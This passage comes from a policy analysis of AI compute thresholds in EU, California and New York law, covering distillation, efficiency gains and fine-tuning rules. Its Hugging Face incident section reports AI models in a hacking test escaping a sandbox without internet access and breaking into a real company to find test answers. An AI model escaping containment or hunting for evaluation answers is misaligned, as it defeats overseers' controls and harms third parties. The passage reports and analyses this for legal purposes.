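
The compute used to generate data from another company is harder still to estimate. The distillation example's 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP assumes that a teacher with 200 billion active parameters generated 8 trillion tokens, at two operations per parameter for each token. Commercial developers often keep the size of their models secret. If the student's developer guessed that the teacher had 100 billion active parameters, its estimate would fall to 1.6 × 10²⁴ and the student's total to 9.6 × 10²⁴, below the threshold. The buyer also might not know if the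 seller had discarded nine out of every ten samples. The AI Office acknowledged both difficulties in its draft, which would have allowed reasonable estimates.

### Later updates and related models

Under the EU guidelines, a model's life begins with its large pre-training run, and everything the same provider later does to it counts as part of the same model. If a provider releases a model at 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and later adds 2 × 10²⁴ of reinforcement learning, the model crosses the 10²⁵ threshold. There is some legal doubt about this, because the Act's explanatory text describes the total as covering work "prior to deployment", while the guidelines require providers to monitor the total throughout the model's life. Changes by a different company fall under a separate test, based on one third of the original model's compute.

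The EU and California both add up the compute that a developer itself uses on a model, so splitting a long training run into shorter stages should not reduce the count in either place.

Developers often make many versions of one model, such as one for chat and another for programming. If several versions are above a threshold, the Frontier Model Forum recommends reporting only the best one in a fixed period, such as six months. This would save a lot of paperwork, but "best" could mean the highest score on general tests, and a version with extra training in biology might score lower overall and still be more dangerous. California requires a new transparency report for each "substantially modified" version, but large developers define "substantial" in their own safety frameworks.

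Another gap involves models that work together but were not trained together. Under the Forum's method, a chat model and a separate safety filter count as two models. Four specialised models that pass work to each other inside one product would likewise count as four. If each were trained with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the total would be 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but no model would exceed a threshold of 10²⁶.

### Who can check a count

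In the EU, the provider must estimate a model's total training compute before the large pre-training run begins. If the estimate is above 10²⁵ FLOP, the provider must send the Commission the figure, to two significant digits, and explain how it reached it. If the estimate is below that threshold, the provider only has to keep monitoring its use of compute. The Commission is therefore least likely to be notified of the models whose counts most need checking. It can ask for information, but it has few people to analyse the answers. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff.

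*Training Compute Thresholds* lists outside verification as one of the advantages of compute, but this depends on what outsiders can see. Anyone can count the parameters of an open-weight model, and if the developer discloses how many tokens it used, the first formula gives a rough estimate of pre-training compute. For a private model, outsiders usually don't know the number of parameters or tokens.

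If the developer rented its chips, the cloud company has useful records. In the 20,000-chip example, it would know that the chips could have performed at most about 1.04 × 10²⁶ operations in 60 days. The run would have passed the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ at any utilisation above about 10%, so these records would be almost enough to show that it did, provided that all the chips were training the same model. The records alone would not show whether the run passed California's threshold, which would require utilisation above about 96%. Utilisation that high is very unlikely in practice, but a run twice as long would leave real doubt. If the developer owns its data centres, it may be the only one with the records.

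California does not require developers to publish or file a compute figure. A developer decides for itself whether it has passed 10²⁶ operations, and if it concludes that it has not, it does not have to explain why. An employee could report a false count, but SB 53's whistleblower protections cover staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents. The engineers who run the chips and would know the real number may have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

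## Distillation: small models trained on the outputs of large ones

Most rules for counting training compute leave the teacher model's compute out of the student model's total. How much this matters depends on how much of the teacher's ability a student can gain, and at what cost.

### How a developer distils a model

The developer collects prompts, such as mathematics problems or programming tasks, sends them to the teacher and saves the answers. It often discards answers that fail a check, for instance code that doesn't run. It then trains the student to give the same answers to the same prompts. The student is usually an existing pre-trained model, so it can already read and write and only has to learn how the teacher handles these tasks.

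At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token it could produce next. A developer that can see the teacher's probabilities, because it owns the teacher or has its weights, can train the student to match all of them. The training algorithm tries to minimise a number called the *loss*, which for each token is

loss = −Σ p(v) × log q(v)

Here p(v) is the probability the teacher gives token v, q(v) is the student's probability for the same token, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The loss is lowest when the two sets of probabilities are equal. Suppose the teacher gives three possible tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the student gives them 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The loss is 0.97 (with natural logarithms), and it would fall to 0.90 if the student matched the teacher exactly.

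Companies that sell access to a model often return only text. The student's developer then knows which token y the teacher chose but not how likely the alternatives were, and the loss becomes −log q(y). If the teacher chose the first token in the example, the loss is 0.69, and the student learns nothing from that answer about how the teacher ranked the other two. Over many answers to the same prompt, the average text-only loss approaches the loss computed from the teacher's full probabilities, so the student can learn the same thing from text, but it needs more answers.

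### How much ability transfers

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, together with six students. It had fine-tuned existing open-weight models from Alibaba (Qwen) and Meta (Llama) on about 800,000 samples, roughly 600,000 of them reasoning problems with worked solutions. DeepSeek reported these scores on two mathematics tests:

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
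| --- | --- | --- |
| R1, the teacher | 79.8% | 97.3% |
| Student, 70 billion parameters (Llama) | 70.0% | 94.5% |
| Student, 32 billion (Qwen) | 72.6% | 94.3% |
| Student, 7 billion (Qwen) | 55.5% | 92.8% |
| Student, 1.5 billion (Qwen) | 28.9% | 83.9% |
| 32 billion (Qwen), reinforcement learning without a teacher | 47.0% | 91.6% |

The last row is the most useful comparison. DeepSeek trained a Qwen model of the same size by trial and error, and it scored more than 25 points lower on AIME, the harder test, than the model trained on R1's outputs. That gap is large enough to matter, though small differences in that column mean little because AIME has only 30 problems a year.

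The fine-tuning also used very little compute. If the samples averaged 5,000 tokens and the 32-billion-parameter student was trained on each one twice, it took about 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP. Alibaba had pre-trained the Qwen models on up to 18 trillion tokens, which takes about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model of this size, so distillation added less than a thousandth to the total.

More recent students have learned to carry out long tasks as well as solve problems. Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano (2026), in *CoT-Proxy*, trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, on larger models' actions without showing it their full reasoning. They also penalised the student for drifting too far from its original behaviour. On AppWorld, a test of everyday errands in simulated apps, copying the actions of a 27-billion-parameter teacher raised the student's score from 7% to 18%. Adding short summaries of the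 teacher's reasoning raised it to 35%. The student reached 48% when it was trained on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, using only Luna's visible outputs and the reasoning summaries that OpenAI provides. Its score on SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real software bugs, rose from 3% to 28%.

That is still well below what leading models score, so this student is clearly not a frontier model. But a dense model of its size would have to train on more than 400 trillion tokens to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, so in practice compute thresholds will not cover models this small, whatever they learn from a teacher.

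Student models do better still when trained on the teacher's complete reasoning. For *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026), OpenAI trained copies of one base model on two kinds of data. According to *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, one group learned from exact reasoning traces and the other from summaries and final answers, and the first generally scored higher on cybersecurity tests. OpenAI has a commercial interest in hiding its traces, but the result is plausible and fits the gains from summaries that Kopiczko and colleagues found.

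OpenAI has made the reasoning traces much harder to obtain. In its own tests, extraction attempts succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra (O'Shei, 2026, *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*). O'Shei objects that customers need the traces too, because they often give the first sign that an automated process is going wrong. The experiments with GPT-5.6 Luna also suggest that hiding the traces slows distillation without stopping it.

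Estimates of the compute that distillation saves vary widely. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* puts the saving at up to about tenfold, partly because students have often been seven to ten times smaller than their teachers, though a smaller student is not necessarily as good as its teacher. In a direct comparison in the paper, the best distilled models matched models trained without a teacher with 60% less compute. At that rate, a student trained with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP would perform like a model trained without a teacher at California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. All of these measurements predate 2025, and none includes the compute used to train the teacher.

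### What students do not inherit

A distilled model learns what its training examples cover. In 2023, Gudibande and colleagues trained small models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged the models' answers to be about as good as ChatGPT's, but more targeted tests found little improvement on tasks that were rare in the training data. The small models had reproduced ChatGPT's style better than its knowledge. A distilled model can therefore look more reliable than it is, especially on unusual requests.

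Safety training can be lost in the same way. If the prompts are all programming tasks, the teacher rarely refuses, so the student sees few refusals to copy. The student also cannot learn the filters that a company runs alongside its model, because they are not part of the model. DeepSeek put R1 through a late round of reinforcement learning meant partly to make it harmless. It collected the students' training samples before that round and did not give the students a similar round of their own.

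Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) argues that models distilled without permission are unlikely to keep the original safeguards. This follows from how distillation works, but Anthropic did not publish measurements. A developer that wants a cautious student model can include refusals in the training data or add safety training afterwards, but the law usually gives it no reason to if the student is below the compute threshold.

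### The accusations of 2026

On February 12, 2026, OpenAI sent US lawmakers a memo accusing DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on the abilities of American models, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026). Just Security reports that OpenAI also accused DeepSeek employees of finding ways around its access restrictions.

On February 23, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. DeepSeek had used 800,000 samples to make all six smaller models it distilled from R1. MiniMax's alleged total was about 16 times that number, and DeepSeek's was less than a fifth of it.

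The EU requires providers to count the compute used to generate private synthetic data, but this would add almost nothing to the total even for a campaign of 16 million answers. If the answers averaged 2,000 tokens and the teacher had 200 billion active parameters, generating them all took about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, or 0.13% of the EU's 10²⁵ threshold.

The US government soon made the same accusation. In April a White House memo alleged that Chinese campaigns were using tens of thousands of proxy accounts, ASIS International reported. In July a White House official accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3 (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*). In September the NSA, CISA and FBI named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale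 Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and said that the Chinese government was probably aware of it.

Some of the evidence is weaker than the agencies' wording implies. They list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the teachers for DeepSeek's R1 and V3, but both came out months after R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures do not quantify distillation's role in China's wider AI sector.

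Later that month, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described attempts since early July to extract its models' hidden reasoning. OpenAI linked part of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot but offered no hard evidence, according to Johnson (2026) in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*.

China's commerce ministry called the agencies' allegations groundless. A spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique used by developers everywhere, including American ones, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Anthropic agrees that the technique is legitimate in itself and says that leading developers routinely distil their own models into cheaper versions. It objects to fraudulent accounts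 and broken terms of service. The charge of a double standard has some force, though, because American AI companies face lawsuits from writers, artists and media organisations over training on their work without permission.

By mid-November, these accusations had produced more proposals than binding rules. The security agencies advised American companies to share information and to subtly degrade their models' answers when they suspect distillation. In October, two House members introduced a bill that would direct NIST, the US standards agency, to write voluntary guidance (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). NIST would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from ordinary sharing among open models. Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, was still urging Congress to pass another bill,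 the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, and calling for trade sanctions on the Chinese labs. On November 20, a joint report from two House committees recommended imposing costs on illicit extraction (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026).

All these measures treat distillation as theft by foreign competitors. They would not settle whether a student model needs the same safety checks as its teacher, including when the copying is legal.

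### New York's distillation clause

New York's legislature did address that question in the first version of the RAISE Act, which it passed in 2025. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the bill covered models above its thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and $100 million, as well as any model "produced by applying knowledge distillation to a frontier model" if its compute cost "exceeds five million dollars".

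Baker McKenzie's *The Big Apple Sends Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education Act* reports that the bill defines knowledge distillation as any supervised learning technique that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with similar or equivalent capabilities.

The drafters presumably had in mind a student of a single covered teacher. The clause applied if the student cost $6 million and performed about as well as the teacher, but not if it cost $4 million or was clearly weaker. The text was unclear about whether the cost included the student's original pre-training. At $2 per chip-hour, with chips averaging 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, distilling R1 into the 32-billion-parameter student would have cost about $2,000. Adding the pre-training brings the total to $4.8 million, just under the floor. R1 was too small to be a covered teacher anyway. The clause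 also required the teacher to have passed the two main thresholds itself, so it did not cover a student's own students.

If a student model had several teachers, one covered teacher was apparently enough to make the student covered too, and the bill set no minimum share of the training data that had to come from that teacher. A developer that took 1% of its samples from a covered model might have had to argue over whether that 1% "produced" the student. But if every teacher had been trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations, the student would have been exempt even if it combined all their best abilities.

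The definition of distillation is harder to apply to public text. Anyone who trains on recent web pages is training on some output from large models, usually without knowing which ones, and the definition, read literally, could cover this. But the phrase "applying knowledge distillation to a frontier model" suggests a deliberate act, so a court would probably have excluded accidental copying. A developer that deliberately used a published collection of a covered model's answers would have had a weaker defence. The EU's counting rule, by contrast, always excludes the compute used to generate publicly available synthetic data.

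Burgher Gray's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) criticised the clause as too broad, warning that it would impose the full rules on a startup with $30 million in capital that spent $5 million on distillation. This seems to be a misreading, because the duties applied only to a "large developer", defined as one that had spent more than $100 million in total on computation for frontier models. The startup would have been exempt, as would most outsiders that copied a leading model cheaply. The clause mainly extended the duties of companies the law already covered to include their smaller models.

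Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the 2026 amendments removed the clause. New York followed California's definition, which never mentioned distillation (DLA Piper, 2025). The clause might have had more effect under the amended law than under the original, because all frontier developers now have some duties, whatever their revenue. If the clause had stayed, a small company with a $6 million student model distilled from a covered teacher would have had to publish a transparency report.

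*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* proposes two other ways to cover students. One is to regulate every student of a covered teacher, with no minimum cost, which would bring in thousands of harmless small models. The other is to divide the threshold by ten for distilled models, giving 10²⁵ in the United States and 10²⁴ in the EU. A regulator would then need to know only that a model had a teacher, not which one. But so many developers now train on model-generated data that this might lower the threshold for almost everyone.

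### Whether developers distil to avoid rules

The first condition for migration, a regulatory cost gap, exists but is small compared with the other savings. At the same chip prices, a run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $139 million. Matching its result with 60% less compute would save $83 million, about twelve times the $7 million a year assumed earlier for a large developer's compliance. A company would therefore distil to save on compute even if it saved nothing on compliance.

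Students meet the second condition, being a close substitute, only for some purposes. A customer who wants help with routine programming may not notice the difference between student and teacher, but one with unusual or difficult problems probably will. Students have a continuing link to the regulated core, the third condition, because they depend on their teachers for new material. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's alleged campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. But unlike the banks that guaranteed conduit paper, the teacher's developer has promised nothing to the student's customers.

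A company that distils its own model is the closest match to a conduit. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* describes a developer that trains a teacher above the threshold, never releases it, and sells a student below the threshold. In California the company would still be a frontier developer because it trained the teacher, and a large frontier developer would have to report on risks from using the teacher internally. The company would not have to publish a transparency report for the student, the model the public would use.

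None of this shows that a company has distilled a model to escape an AI safety law. The agencies and Anthropic say the motives are to save time and money, so for compute thresholds this counts as drift. Better evidence of migration would be a choice that only the rule could explain, such as a developer publishing its synthetic data just to keep a student model under the EU's compute threshold.

US restrictions on selling advanced chips to China may already be having this effect, because they make training from scratch harder there and distillation more attractive. Anthropic argues that distillation undermines those controls by giving Chinese labs another way to close the gap. It adds that distilling at scale also takes advanced chips, so the controls limit distillation too.

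## Powerful models that need less training compute

A developer can only distil from a teacher model that already exists. Three other methods, which frontier developers can also use, increase capability without a matching rise in training compute: better algorithms and data, reinforcement learning after pre-training, and more computation when the model runs.

### Better algorithms and data

Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, analysed more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. If a result takes C operations today, then after t months it takes

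C × 2^(−t/8)

The table applies this to a result that took 10²⁶ FLOP in January 2026, when California's SB 53 came into force.

| Halving time | January 2027 | January 2028 | Time for a tenfold fall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 months | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | 3.6 × 10²⁴ | 17 months |
| 8 months | 3.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 27 months |
| 14 months | 5.5 × 10²⁵ | 3.0 × 10²⁵ | 47 months |

On the middle estimate, a developer could match that model with about a third of the compute by the time New York's and Illinois's laws take effect. The models exempted by a fixed threshold therefore become more capable every year, even if no developer is trying to avoid the rule.

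The eight-month figure is based on how well models predict text, which is only loosely related to what they can do for a user or an attacker. It may also overstate what small developers gain. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) tested individual innovations on small models. Together with estimates from other research, these tests accounted for less than a 100-fold improvement, out of an estimated 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Much of the rest came from techniques that help more as models get bigger, especially the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Progress could therefore be faster near the legal thresholds, where training runs are largest, than among small models.

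Better data has a similar effect. Developers use models to filter text, grade its quality and write out the missing steps in mathematics problems. Generating synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about a quarter as much compute as all of its pre-training, according to Epoch AI, which considers phi-4 an extreme case. Moonshot used models to build practice tasks for Kimi K2, including the tools and marking schemes. The usual rules for counting training compute were not designed for this kind of work.

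### Reinforcement learning after pre-training

Epoch AI compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, a reasoning model probably built on it. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and from 50% to 95% on the hardest level of the MATH test. The extra training probably used less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, and using the same amount for more pre-training would have achieved almost nothing.

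Part of that gain came from letting o1 think for longer before it answered, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training. OpenAI also never confirmed that o1 started from GPT-4o. DeepSeek's R1-Zero involves less guesswork because its base model is public. Its score on AIME 2024 rose from 10% to 71% during 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning, which used about a fifth as much compute as pre-training.

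SB 53 counts the compute used for reinforcement learning, but it gives every training operation the same weight, so amounts this small make little difference to the total. Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, then uses another 10% to train it to reason. The total is 8.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, still below California's threshold, but the model may be far better at mathematics and programming than it was after pre-training.

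This period of low training compute can't last forever. In 2025, the compute developers used for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute was growing four- to fivefold a year. If reasoning training started at 10% of pre-training compute, it would catch up within about half a year. After that, it could grow only as fast as the developer's supply of chips, and total training compute would start to climb again.

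Caputo (2025) argued in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that regulators could rely on compute because scaling up pre-training took scarce chips, which left only a few companies to watch. If other methods took over, more companies would reach the frontier and regulators could no longer focus on a few. Caputo cited reports that returns from pre-training were already falling. Developers kept scaling anyway, so compute remained a constraint, though not the only one.

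### More computation when the model runs

A model can reason at greater length, or make many attempts at a problem and keep the best. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem 5% of the time would have a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 50 independent attempts. Real attempts tend to fail in similar ways, so the true figure is lower. Repeated attempts also require some way to recognise a correct answer. That is easy when the task is to break into a computer, because the attacker can see whether it worked.

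*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) found that, in the board game Hex, ten times more training compute could replace about 15 times more compute during play. For language models, Snell and colleagues (2024) found that extra inference compute could let a small model beat one 14 times larger, but only on problems that the small model already solved sometimes. On the hardest problems, more pre-training worked better.

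Pistillo and Villalobos, in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, list heavy use of inference as one of four ways to stay below a threshold. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, says it might reduce the training compute needed for a capability by a factor of 100, from 10²⁶ FLOP in a model that answers in one pass to 10²⁴ in one that uses more compute at inference. Nobody has shown that this holds across tasks, and Snell's result suggests it doesn't hold for the hardest ones.

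Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how often people use the model. Suppose, for illustration, that the Hex rate applies and an ordinary answer takes 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP (1,000 tokens from a model with 100 billion active parameters). A developer that trains with 10²⁵ FLOP instead of 10²⁶ saves 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP but then uses an extra 2.8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP on each answer. The extra compute cancels out the saving after about 32 billion answers, which a popular chatbot could reach within weeks. Someone who needs only 1,000 answers would use almost no extra compute. The exchange is therefore poor for a mass-market product but very good for a small number of difficult, valuable tasks, and a serious cyberattack or a weapons project is more like the second case.

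Often a company that runs the model, or a customer who pays for more attempts, rather than the developer, decides how much inference to use, and may do so long after the developer has finished counting compute. Software built around a model can also add abilities. Epoch AI points out that Anthropic's Claude Code gives a model access to programming tools, which makes it a much better programmer with no extra training. Ansari found that the EU's AI Act and the revoked US executive order set no threshold for inference.

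### Leading models below 10²⁶

In October 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that outside analysts put only a few models above 10²⁶ FLOP, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI, and expected other major labs to cross that threshold soon. It warned that efficiency gains could leave risky models below the threshold. DeepSeek's latest models, for example, already fell below California's threshold, although US government tests had found them much easier to hijack or jailbreak than comparable American models.

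More compute had also stopped being a reliable sign of a newer or better model. The September 2025 analysis *Why GPT-5 Used Less Training Compute Than GPT-4.5* estimated that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 because it had shifted effort to post-training.

In early December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models released that year had been trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. If that is right, a threshold set at that level to capture frontier models did not cover most of the year's releases from a leading developer.

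McCandlish gave no totals for individual models and no counting method. Including the compute another model used to generate training data could push a model at 9 × 10²⁵ over the line, but probably not one at 2 × 10²⁵. "Most" also leaves room for one or more models above the line, and one is enough to make Anthropic a frontier developer in California, with a duty to publish a safety framework. But SB 53's transparency and incident reports concern frontier models, so if McCandlish counted as the statute does, Anthropic had no legal duty to publish a transparency report for most of the models it released.

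### The Hugging Face incident

A model can be above the compute threshold and still cause an incident that the law does not reach. On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that the break-in came from its own test of how well GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model could hack. OpenAI had turned off the usual safety filters and run the test in a computing environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The models found a previously unknown flaw, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test answers.

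In August an official from the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told a hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, according to Mission Local. People have since explained the gap in different ways.

"Threshold" could refer to the compute line of 10²⁶ FLOP, but no public evidence shows that either model was below it. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, by the lawyers Arnold and Llerena (2026), treats both as frontier models and looks for the problem elsewhere.

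OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, according to *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026). But the law already covers some of what happens before release. The state's incident form must include a question about whether an incident involved "internal use of a frontier model", according to the statutory text on Counsel Stack, which would be pointless if internal incidents never counted.

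That leaves the definition of an incident. SB 53 lists four kinds, and three of them require actual harm, from bodily injury up to a catastrophe. The fourth requires no injury, but it has several conditions, and Arnold and Llerena doubt that the hack met them all:

- The model must use deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The agents bypassed their restrictions, but it is unclear whether they hid what they were doing.
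- This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reads this as excluding OpenAI's test. Arnold and Llerena disagree, since the test was meant to measure hacking on set tasks and nobody designed it to provoke an attack on a real company.
- The behaviour must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". This is the hardest condition to meet, because the damage was limited and nobody was hurt.

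The lawyers' reading seems the best explanation because it accounts for the official's answer without assuming anything about compute. If it is right, a lower compute threshold would not have changed the outcome. New York and Illinois use the same definition, so they will have the same gap in January. The outcome in the conduit contracts also depended on the definition of a triggering event, although banks wrote that definition rather than legislators.

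California's later actions are consistent with this. In November the state published a report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists the report's recommendations, which include wider incident reporting and independent testing throughout training and development. Officials were evidently worried about the development stage as well. Two days before the report came out, the attorney general had sued OpenAI over the hack. According to Rubio-Licht's *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template* (2026), the two main claims are unfair competition and public nuisance, and a legal expert quoted there called both arguments novel and untested. If there had been a clear breach of SB 53, the attorney general would probably have made it the main claim.

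### Whether compute still works as a filter

The computer scientist Sara Hooker argues that compute thresholds are shortsighted. According to Ansari's summary, she holds that the relationship between training compute and risk is not stable, and that more compute does not always mean more risk. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued that rules should apply to large developers instead of to models above a compute threshold. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier California bill, he wrote that covering only the most expensive, largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", KQED recounts. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same kind of threshold.

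Defenders of compute thresholds accept much of this. LawAI, a legal research institute, told California in 2025 that any threshold will become obsolete, but that a law needs one and a compute threshold was preferable to one based on the developer. Epoch AI expects the most advanced capabilities to keep appearing where spending on compute is highest. Testing models directly for dangerous capabilities would be more accurate, but someone would still have to decide which of the many models to test.

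The defence of compute thresholds as a first filter was stronger in 2025 than it is now. A first filter has to catch most of the dangerous models, and a threshold that misses most of a leading developer's releases fails to do that. The problem is as much the level of the threshold as the use of compute to set it, since the EU's lower threshold may well catch the same releases.

Lowering the compute threshold would therefore help, but perhaps not for long. Epoch AI argues that periodic updates would be enough if only pre-training algorithms were improving. They are probably not enough when reinforcement learning, synthetic data and inference all add capability at different rates, because two models with the same total compute can then have very different capabilities, and no single threshold can separate them. Compute still seems worth keeping as one criterion for deciding which models the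 law covers, provided it isn't the only one.

So far this is drift, because developers adopted these methods to make better models for less money and would have done so without any AI law. A company trying to escape SB 53 would have little reason to favour reinforcement learning, since it counts toward the compute total just as pre-training does. Relying more on inference would suit the company better because inference doesn't count, but it soon becomes expensive for a chatbot with many users.

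Training compute totals for individual models would help show whether developers are limiting compute to avoid the law or simply need less of it because training has become more efficient. If they are avoiding the law, the totals should bunch at around 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with few just above 10²⁶, much as financial activity bunches below size limits. If the cause is efficiency, the totals should be spread out, with no gap just above 10²⁶. McCandlish's statement is consistent with either pattern.

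## Fine-tuning and modifying another developer's model

Many companies never pre-train a model, but train another developer's model further on their own data. The original developer has then tested a different model from the one the final customers use, and the company doing the further training may have used too little compute for any rule to apply to it.

The text of the EU's AI Act does not settle who is responsible for a modified general-purpose model. *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a guide by the law firm Orrick, says it could be the original provider, the modifier or both.

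### The EU's one-third rule

Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a downstream modifier becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

Because the limit is a third of the compute used to train the original model, a company that starts with a more powerful model can modify it more without becoming a provider. Suppose a company modifies a model using 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU's systemic-risk threshold for a whole model. If the original took 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the limit is 2 × 10²⁵ and the company stays outside the rule. If the original took only 2 × 10²⁵, the limit is about 6.7 × 10²⁴ and the company becomes a provider.

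The Commission chose a relative limit because training a larger model on the same amount of data takes more compute, so a fixed limit would be harder on people who modify large models. The relative limit is fair to modifiers, but a change doesn't become less dangerous because the original model took a lot of compute to train.

If a modifier doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, the limit is a third of the relevant EU threshold. That is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP if the original is a systemic-risk model and 3.3 × 10²² FLOP if it is an ordinary general-purpose model. In the first example, not knowing this figure would cut the company's limit to a sixth of what it would otherwise be, so the company would have good reason to ask the original developer.

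According to the European Commission, a developer whose modification exceeds the threshold has to document only its own changes and the new training data. But if the original model carries systemic risk, the developer also takes on the systemic-risk duties for the new version, including notifying the Commission and testing the model. According to the guidelines, this is because the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risk.

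The rule is only indicative, and it leaves some awkward cases. Many developers let customers fine-tune a model without giving them the weights. The guidelines treat control of the weights as an important factor in deciding who modified the model, but leave the decision to be made case by case. They also set no limit for a series of modifications. If three independent companies in turn each add 30% to the compute of the model they receive, the final model has 2.2 times the original compute, yet none of them is a provider under a literal reading of the rule.

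### Two Californian approaches

California's SB 53 has no separate test for companies that modify another developer's model. Its compute count includes any changes that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model", which could be another company's model. But it defines a frontier developer as a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough compute to meet the threshold. The most natural reading is that a company counts its own later training toward the threshold but not another company's earlier training.

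Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and a second company adds another 9 × 10²⁵. The total, 1.8 × 10²⁶, is well over California's threshold, but probably neither company is a frontier developer, though a single company that did all the training would be.

SB 1047, the bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, included a test for fine-tuning. Under the text in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, 2024), a company that fine-tuned a covered model would have become responsible for a new covered model if it used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and spent more than $10 million. At the chip prices assumed earlier, 3 × 10²⁵ operations cost about $42 million, so any fine-tuning that met the compute threshold would also have exceeded the spending threshold.

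Below that level, the original developer still had to take reasonable care that neither its model nor any "covered model derivative" posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties. But the definition of a derivative included copies fine-tuned with less than 3 × 10²⁵ operations only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Under a literal reading, a copy that someone fine-tuned for $1 million was neither a new covered model nor a derivative. This looks like a drafting mistake, and the original developer's safety protocol still had to address modifications in general, whatever they cost.

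The table shows whether the second company would take on a developer's duties.

| Original model | Added by the second company | EU one-third rule | SB 53 | SB 1047 (vetoed) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ | No | No | No |
| 2 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ | Yes | No | No |
| 9 × 10²⁵ | 9 × 10²⁵ | Yes | Probably not | Unclear |
| 2 × 10²⁶ | 4 × 10²⁵ | No | Probably not | Yes |

### How much compute a significant change takes

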